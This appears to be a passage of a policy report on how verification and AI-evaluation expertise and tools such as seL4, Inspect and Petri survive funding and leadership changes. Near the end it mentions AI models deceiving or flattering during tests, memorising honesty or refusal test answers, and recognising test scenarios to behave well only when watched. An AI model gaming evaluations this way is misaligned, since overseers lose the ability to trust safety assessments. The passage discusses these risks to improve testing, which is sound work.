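In May 2021 CSIRO disbanded the Data61 research group behind the secure operating system seL4. iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS* reported that staff would move to AI projects or lose their jobs. Less than two weeks earlier, CSIRO had announced $100 million for five growth areas, including AI. Its chief executive, Larry Marshall, said that seL4 did not fit the agency's new focus on AI and that he did not think a spin-out company was feasible in Australia (Sadler, *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped*).

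CSIRO also argued that seL4 was mature and had enough support elsewhere. This is reasonable in principle, because a public laboratory that never hands anything over will have no room for new work. Gernot Heiser, the team's founder, disputed the argument on his blog. *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done* (microkerneldude, 2021) lists what the team had not yet proved. The team had no complete guarantee that an untrusted program couldn't delay a critical one, and no proof for seL4 on computers with several processor cores.

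Heiser had an obvious interest in saying so, but the list is specific and the gaps matter. For example, a monitor that must take over a drone within a second needs guarantees about timing as well as memory. People could already use seL4, as CSIRO said, but Heiser was right that the research wasn't finished.

Outside funding did not protect the team either. Heiser writes that the US Air Force was helping to pay for research on timing, and that CSIRO took the unusual step of returning the money. Even when a sponsor pays for research, the host decides whether to employ the researchers.

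The University of New South Wales (UNSW) gave the seL4 team six months of funding less than two weeks after CSIRO confirmed its decision. In iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline*, Heiser says the team had already lost more than half its members over the previous year. The team moved to the university in July. In November, microkerneldude (2021) described 60-hour weeks spent undoing the harm to the team and to seL4 in *Dishonest and Contradictory*.

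The seL4 Foundation, a separate organisation that the team had set up in April 2020, helped to keep the kernel going. CSIRO's *seL4 developers create open source foundation* describes it as a neutral body for funding and steering seL4. When CSIRO withdrew a year later, companies that relied on the kernel could already coordinate and contribute money through the foundation.

Public research funding continued alongside the foundation. Trustworthy Systems has since extended seL4's proofs to RISC-V, an open processor design, and credits a grant from the Australian Research Council. The Australian government was still paying for proofs about seL4, now through a university, after its own laboratory had declared the work mature.

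### Three names in three years

The US center shows how an institution can survive while its leadership keeps changing:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The Commerce Department creates the US AI Safety Institute |
| February 2025 | Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announces her departure |
| June 2025 | Commerce renames it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| April 2026 | Commerce chooses Collin Burns as director, drops him within days and appoints Chris Fall |
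| Summer 2026 | Fall resigns after about three months, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, takes over temporarily |
| Autumn 2026 | The center gets its third name |

In February 2025, news outlets reported that the administration planned to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, which threatened the survival of its AI safety institute. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) explains that the plan targeted people on probation, typically in their first year, and that most of the institute's staff were new. A 15% cut across NIST could therefore have removed most of the institute. Meyer thought it seemed "effectively done for", but it survived and was signing new testing agreements in 2026.

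Burns, a researcher who had worked at two leading AI companies, was gone before he could do anything, but accounts of what happened differ. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* reports that he was out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. According to Mitchell's sources, he was still going through the hiring process when the department selected Fall.

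An official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks. In early November the center still didn't have one. Raman had taken charge of NIST only at the end of June, so he was still learning that job while doing another.

This is a serious weakness in a body that relies on voluntary agreements. A company deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model wants to know who will protect it and whether next year's director will keep the same promises. According to The Next Web, the Commerce Department deleted a web page about a testing agreement with Microsoft, Google and xAI in May 2026 without explanation.

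The center's budget is also small. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. If an employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers.

Changes in leadership do not necessarily stop technical work. In the summer of 2026 the center assessed Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI, even though officials had halted its own public reports. The name changes may have done little harm in themselves, since Britain also renamed its institute and gave it far more money. The staff departures are more worrying, but the Associated Press, which reported them, did not give a number.

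### Students, customers and company strategy

A doctoral student who writes a verifier usually graduates and leaves the university after about five years, often around the time the tool becomes useful to others, and many research grants end sooner. The work on Reluplex continued because some of its creators went on to build Marabou, which Collins Aerospace was using by 2023. The yearly verification competition also gives university groups a reason to maintain their software, since a tool that no longer works scores nothing.

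But a university could fund work on seL4 when a national laboratory would not. The work didn't have to fit a national AI strategy, so the university's computer science school only had to decide that a dozen experts were worth funding for half a year.

Company teams can be very stable when customers pay for them. Collins hired a formal methods specialist in 1996, won work from several government agencies, and was still publishing on the subject in 2023. Public money also helped train people who later moved between companies. In 2000 Darren Cofer was lead author of a paper from a NASA-funded Honeywell project to verify an aircraft operating system. Twenty years later he described the runway monitors that Collins had built for DARPA.

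A safety team with no paying customer depends much more on the company's strategy. In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, joined Anthropic to continue similar research, so the field kept his expertise.

Leike could do this because several companies wanted people like him. Someone who has spent ten years proving properties of flight software has fewer potential employers, and one such as Amazon may want the skill for something other than aviation. When such a person leaves a public laboratory, their knowledge of aircraft is more likely to be lost than their knowledge of formal methods, which probably survives.

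### Which arrangements kept the expertise?

Langley's arrangement worked best because it combined a permanent employer, several sponsors and a prover that people elsewhere also used, so no single decision was likely to end the work. The seL4 team also had outside sponsors and users, but it had only one employer and lost more than half its people when that employer changed its priorities. The foundation and the university saved the kernel and the remaining team.

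DARPA programs run for fixed terms, which is less of a problem if someone else employs the experts before and after. HACMS could end in 2017 without endangering the seL4 microkernel because seL4's experts had another employer. The Armory test bed began inside the GARD program, so keeping it current after GARD ended required a new arrangement.

AI may soon make the software itself less valuable. If small teams can rebuild a tool as quickly as Vibecheck's two developers caught up with the leading verifiers, governments should worry less about abandoned code and more about losing people who know which property to check and when to distrust the answer, because an agent that can rebuild the code will not necessarily have that judgment.

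Keeping those people costs little compared with the programs that use their work. At $250,000 a year each, two engineers could maintain a tool for ten years for $5 million, half of what the US center receives in one year. It would be sensible to set that money aside when a program starts and pay it to an organisation other than the one running the program.

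## Who releases assurance tools as open source, and who uses them?

Public laboratories, universities and companies all release assurance tools as open source, and public money at least partly funded most of the tools compared here. UK AISI's Inspect has the best evidence of outside use, because independent evaluators have rebuilt their work around it. For many of the others, the evidence is a name on a list or a project with the tool's own developers.

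### What makes a release useful

A drone maker that wants to use a public laboratory's monitoring tool needs to see the code and have an open licence, which lets anyone use, change and share it. If the laboratory publishes code without a licence, copyright law still forbids most copying, so the company can read the tool but can't safely build on it. The company also needs documentation, or it will have to ask the developers how the tool works, and some sign that somebody still maintains it. Outside users are the best evidence that a release meets these needs, since they could have chosen something else.

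Open licences differ in whether a company that sells modified software must share its changes. Under the MIT, BSD and Apache licences, the drone maker could add a feature and sell the result without publishing its changes. Under the GNU General Public License (GPL), it would have to offer its customers the modified source code. This difference matters for a monitor installed in the drone, but hardly at all for a verifier used only within the company.

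### Twelve tools from three sectors

The table applies these tests to four tools from each sector. It has no column for public code because all twelve tools pass that test. Petri and Bloom share a row because Anthropic has combined them.

| Sector | Tool and author | Payer | Licence | Latest activity | Documentation | Outside users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Inspect (UK AISI, Meridian Labs) | UK government | MIT | Code update, June 2026 | User guide, engineering playbook | METR, Apollo Research, other governments |
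| Public | Dioptra (NIST and contractors) | NIST | CC BY 4.0 | Version 1.1.0, undated | Installation guide, tutorial | None named |
| Public | FRET (NASA) | NASA | Apache 2.0 | Version 3.0, 2025 | Manual | CERN, Bosch, universities (2025) |
| Public | Copilot (NASA, Galois and others) | NASA | BSD | Version 4.6.1, January 2026 | Website with examples | Spanish universities, through Ogma (2025) |
| University | Marabou (Stanford, Hebrew University and others) | DARPA, FAA, Intel and others | Modified BSD | Tutorial, July 2026 | System paper, tutorial | Collins Aerospace (2023) |
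| University | α,β-CROWN (Illinois and others) | National Science Foundation, Toyota and others | BSD (core library) | Competition entry, 2026 | Guides and examples | MathWorks (2026) |
| University | NNV (Vanderbilt) | US Air Force, DARPA, National Science Foundation | Unclear | Code update, January 2026 | Full user guide | None named |
| University | KeYmaera X (Karlsruhe, Carnegie Mellon and others) | Unclear | GPL | Version 5.1.2, July 2025 | Website | None named |
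| Company | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (IBM) | IBM, DARPA | MIT | Version 1.20.1, July 2025 | Online guide | Intel, Kyushu University and others |
| Company | HEART (IBM) | Probably the Pentagon | Open source | Undated | Guides and examples | None named outside the Pentagon |
| Company | Petri, with Bloom (Anthropic) | Anthropic | Open source | Petri 3.0, May 2026 | Release posts | UK AISI (by January 2026) |

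The developers and funders of these tools often come from different sectors. Assured Autonomy Tools Portal's *Marabou* lists eleven supporters of the verifier. Five are public bodies, including DARPA and the FAA, five are companies or an industry consortium, and one is a Stanford student research program. Ecosyste.ms' *auto_LiRPA* lists supporters of α,β-CROWN's core library, including the National Science Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Toyota's research institute and MathWorks. VeriVITAL's *NNV* credits three US government funders. Governments at least partly funded eight of the twelve tools, and probably a ninth, HEART.

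Companies also do part of the work on public tools. Ivan Perez, NASA's contact for Copilot, works at NASA's Ames center as an employee of KBR, a contractor. Copilot's website acknowledges NASA contracts with Galois and the National Institute of Aerospace, and in its notice of the January 2026 release, NASA thanks two Galois employees for making the release possible.

Galois has also found faults in Copilot. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) report that they built CopilotVerifier in just under a year and tried it on Copilot's own test examples. It exposed several bugs, including unsafe use of memory. In another case, Copilot defined the sign of zero as 0, but the C code it generated gave 1. A monitor that used the sign of a drone's climb rate to detect climbing would have raised an alarm in level flight.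 The developers have fixed all the bugs described in the paper. Anyone could have done this work because the code is public, but the company that did it had a long connection to the project.

Free code may also depend on software that isn't free. NNV runs in MATLAB, which MathWorks sells, and some of Marabou's optional analyses need a separate commercial solver. Ecosyste.ms's January 2026 listing for NNV shows recent work on the code but no licence. The developers may state one elsewhere, and a cautious company would ask them before building on the code.

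KeYmaera X, a prover for systems that combine software with physical motion, is the least active university tool in the table. Its July 2025 release fixed two bugs (LS-Lab, 2025). That may be enough, because a prover doesn't need constant new features. According to KIT's *KeYmaera X Theorem Prover for Hybrid Systems*, users have to trust a core of only about 2,000 lines of code. The Assured Autonomy ToolsPortal, which collects tools for DARPA's program, lists the prover, but it also lists Copilot, so being listed doesn't show that DARPA paid for a tool.

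Outside use is the hardest test to judge. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac et al., 2024) describes how researchers used Marabou to check a program that schedules computing jobs and to find infinite loops in a robot's navigation. But Guy Amir, the first author of the robot study, is one of Marabou's developers. Collins Aerospace's work on collision avoidance is better evidence of outside use, because Collins needed an answer about someone else's neural network. In July, Isac was still teaching newcomers to install Marabou (*Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, 2026).

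Since its first release of 2026, MathWorks has offered customers an interface to the α,β-CROWN verifier. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows them how to use it on the collision-avoidance networks. The company also helps fund the verifier, so it isn't a disinterested user, but offering the interface to paying customers gives it a reason to keep the interface working.

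Popularity on GitHub, where most of these projects keep their code, is a poor substitute for such evidence. Users there can star a project, much like bookmarking it. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox had about 5,900 stars in March 2026, according to Cankurt, in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*. Good First Issue listed 2,170 for Inspect in June 2026, Ecosyste.ms listed 357 for FRET in June 2025, and SrcLog's *KeYmaeraX-release* listed 83 for the prover in September 2025. Far more programmers train image classifiers than prove theorems about control systems, so these figures probably reflect the size of each tool's audience more than its quality.

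### How open are NASA's tools?

Brat's software list from 2025 shows how much of one public laboratory's work outsiders can get. It has 16 entries:

| Availability | Entries | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Open source, with a public address | 9 | MIKA, FmdTool, Copilot with Ogma, AdaStress, FRET, CoCoSim, IKOS, RACE-ODIN, MESA |
| On request | 3 | AdvoCATE, Drishti, SysAI |
| Under a usage agreement | 2 | R2U2, MARGInS |
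| Not yet released | 2 | SafeDNN, HADES |

Nobody maintains MESA, which leaves eight cases out of 16 in which an outsider could download a maintained tool. AdvoCATE is a borderline case because Brat calls it open source but gives only a person to contact.

Some closed tools also have users outside NASA. Brat names outside users for six of the nine tools with a public address and four of the seven without one, but there are too few tools for this difference to be meaningful. Brat lists Boeing as a user of all four of those closed tools and the German aerospace center as a user of R2U2.

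A large organisation with contacts at NASA can often get a closed tool. Students, small companies and critics without such contacts lose out, and a list of users can't show how many of them gave up trying to get it. Openness also matters more after a project ends. If the only NASA researcher on an open tool leaves, its users can repair it themselves, whereas users of a closed tool may not have the code or the right to change it.

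### Who relies on Inspect?

UK AISI released Inspect in May 2024. By June 2026, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, more than 240 people had contributed to the main code, and a companion collection offered over 200 ready-made evaluations. The playbook itself explains the infrastructure around Inspect, including how to isolate untrusted code and track calls to AI companies' models. Without this guidance, another institute with the same software could spend months working out how to run it safely.

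*Apollo is adopting Inspect*, published by the independent evaluator Apollo Research, lists reasons against switching to Inspect as well as reasons for it. Apollo had already run tens of thousands of test samples on its own framework, and moving its existing tests could take weeks and introduce new bugs. Apollo would also lose control over the design, and it preferred stricter data type checks than Inspect had.

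After a three-month trial, Apollo switched to Inspect anyway, partly because converting its tests for partners who used other software had been painful. Five evaluators with different frameworks would need 5 × 4 = 20 one-way converters to exchange tests freely, but none if they all used the same framework. Inspect's developers also impressed Apollo. They often answered complex questions within minutes or hours and built many features by the next morning. Apollo expected them to maintain Inspect for at least a few years.

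Apollo wrote that it expected Inspect to add features such as secure sandboxes and interpretability tools in future. UK AISI's summary of the decision slightly overstates this by presenting them as features that Apollo cited when it switched.

METR contributes code to Inspect and has built its own cloud platform on top of it. One of METR's engineers calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations, in a quotation UK AISI chose for its own announcement. The platform is stronger evidence of Inspect's importance to METR than the quotation, because building on someone else's software requires a large investment.

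UK AISI reports that other government institutions use Inspect for their evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several national institutes do, but neither names them. The US center has helped shape features of Inspect Scout, the tool for reading transcripts, and contributed to a joint paper with UK AISI on how to review them. This shows close cooperation on a related tool, but doesn't establish that the center runs its own tests in Inspect.

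The evidence that AI companies use these tools is weaker still. UK AISI says companies have used Inspect but does not name them. Its documentation shows how to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but anyone with an account can do that without the company's involvement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri see Inspect as a potential standard for AI companies, public bodies and assurance firms, provided the government keeps supporting it.

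The MIT licence probably helped. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) credits it with making it much easier for organisations to use the software and contribute to it. OpenUK promotes open technology, so it has a reason to favour this view, but Apollo's complaint about conversion also supports it, because a common format is much more useful when nobody has to negotiate to use it.

Wide adoption also means that a scoring bug in Inspect could lead UK AISI, METR and Apollo to report the same wrong result, and their agreement would look like confirmation. With 240 contributors, someone might well notice the bug, but UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) still carried a "beta" label in May. It would be sensible to repeat the most important tests with separate software.

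### Tools that companies built

IBM built the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox before DARPA's GARD program began. Draper, who later ran the program, said GARD "made it better", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*. LF AI & Data, part of the Linux Foundation, now hosts the toolbox and lists people from DARPA, Intel and Kyushu University among the toolbox's contributors and adopters.

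This arrangement solved part of the upkeep problem that DARPA programs leave behind. The library existed before GARD, had another home afterwards, and was still getting new versions in July 2025. But support is limited. According to an undated Linux Foundation dashboard, people from 126 organisations have contributed, yet only three active maintainers can approve changes, and the median response takes 30 days. Inspect's developers were answering Apollo within hours, a large advantage of having a paid team.

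The Pentagon has since worked with the same code again. *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* describes how IBM and JATIC, a Defense Department program for AI testing tools, made a version called HEART for uses such as drones and surveillance. According to JATIC's *Introduction to HEART*, HEART contains a selection of the library's methods, with guides and an interface for people who write little code. A company invented the tool, two defence programs helped develop it, and a nonprofit foundation maintains the original.

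Anthropic developed Petri to test its own models for behaviour such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that the company has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI has also used Petri, according to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), so public institutes use tools from companies as well as supplying tools to them.

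In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Rival companies may be more willing to use a test that Anthropic doesn't control. The transfer doesn't make Anthropic's assessments independent, though, because the company still chooses which tests to run on its models and what to publish.

Inspect, Inspect Scout and Petri now depend heavily on Meridian Labs, a small organisation that works on all three. One of its founders, JJ Allaire, created Inspect and led its development at UK AISI. This arrangement keeps the expertise together, but work on all three tools would suffer if Meridian lost its funding.

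### Why some public tools stay closed

Export control is one common obstacle to releasing tools as open source, though Brat doesn't explain why particular NASA tools are closed. US law restricts the transfer of military technology, and some civilian technology with military uses, to foreigners, and publishing code online makes it available to everyone. NASA's rules for one of its GitHub services therefore exclude export-controlled material. A general tool such as FRET can meet this requirement, but a detailed model of a fighter's flight controls could not. So a laboratory may be able to release its method without the example that would best show it working.

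Classification is stricter because it can cover the test itself, as with the US government's secret hacking benchmark. Even if contract laboratories assessed that benchmark, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes, other evaluators couldn't reuse or correct it.

Contractors' copyright can keep a laboratory from releasing software even when nothing in it is secret. Work by US government employees has no copyright in the United States, but a contractor's work usually does. According to NIST's *Dioptra*, contractors wrote part of the software and either licensed or assigned their rights to NIST. Without those rights, NIST could have released only the parts it wrote itself. A laboratory that wants to publish its software should settle these rights in the contract, before anyone writes code.

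NIST's choice of licence is less sensible. It released Dioptra under CC BY 4.0, which suits text and pictures, but Creative Commons advises against using its licences for software. A company's lawyers would probably find the Apache licence easier to approve.

The same legal caution affects outside contributors. NASA's *FRET* accepts outside code only from people who have signed an agreement. According to Copilot's release notes, the project is accepting outside contributions "again", so it had stopped at some point. Anyone could copy and change either tool, but getting a change into the official version was harder.

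### Publishing the software without the answers

The strongest reason to keep something closed applies to tests, not tools. AI companies train their models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, so a model may have seen a published test and its answers. If m is the share of questions it has memorised and s is its true success rate on new ones, its expected score is

m + (1 − m)s.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. A model that has memorised 250 of them, and would answer 60% of new ones correctly, should score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 70%. A tester couldn't tell from the published questions alone how much of that score came from memorisation, but could compare it with the model's score on an equally difficult private set and calculate the memorised share, m = (0.70 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 25%.

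A model that has memorised the answers to a published test of hacking skill looks more dangerous than it is, which leads to unnecessary caution. Memorised answers to a test of honesty or of refusing harmful requests are a bigger problem, because they make the model look safer than it is. An institute should therefore be more reluctant to publish its behavioural tests than the usual worry about inflated capability scores suggests.

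Keeping test questions secret also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. Inspectors found many mistakes in the AAMP5 chip's specifications, and there is no reason to think test questions have fewer. One compromise is to publish a set of questions after replacing it, so that critics could check the old questions without giving developers an advantage on the new ones.

Petri partly avoids the choice. Its scenarios are public, but another model writes the conversation each time, so the model under test can't just repeat a memorised reply. The tested model might still learn to recognise the type of scenario and behave well whenever it appears. Anthropic has responded with an add-on called Dish, which runs the tests with the instructions and surrounding software the model would have in real use.

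None of this is a good reason to keep Inspect or Dioptra closed, since the software that runs a test doesn't contain the answers. Inspect's ready-made evaluations are more exposed, because they include many benchmarks that were already public. They are useful for checking that a new test setup works and for rough comparisons between models. But for a decision about whether a model is safe to release, an institute needs questions the model has never seen.
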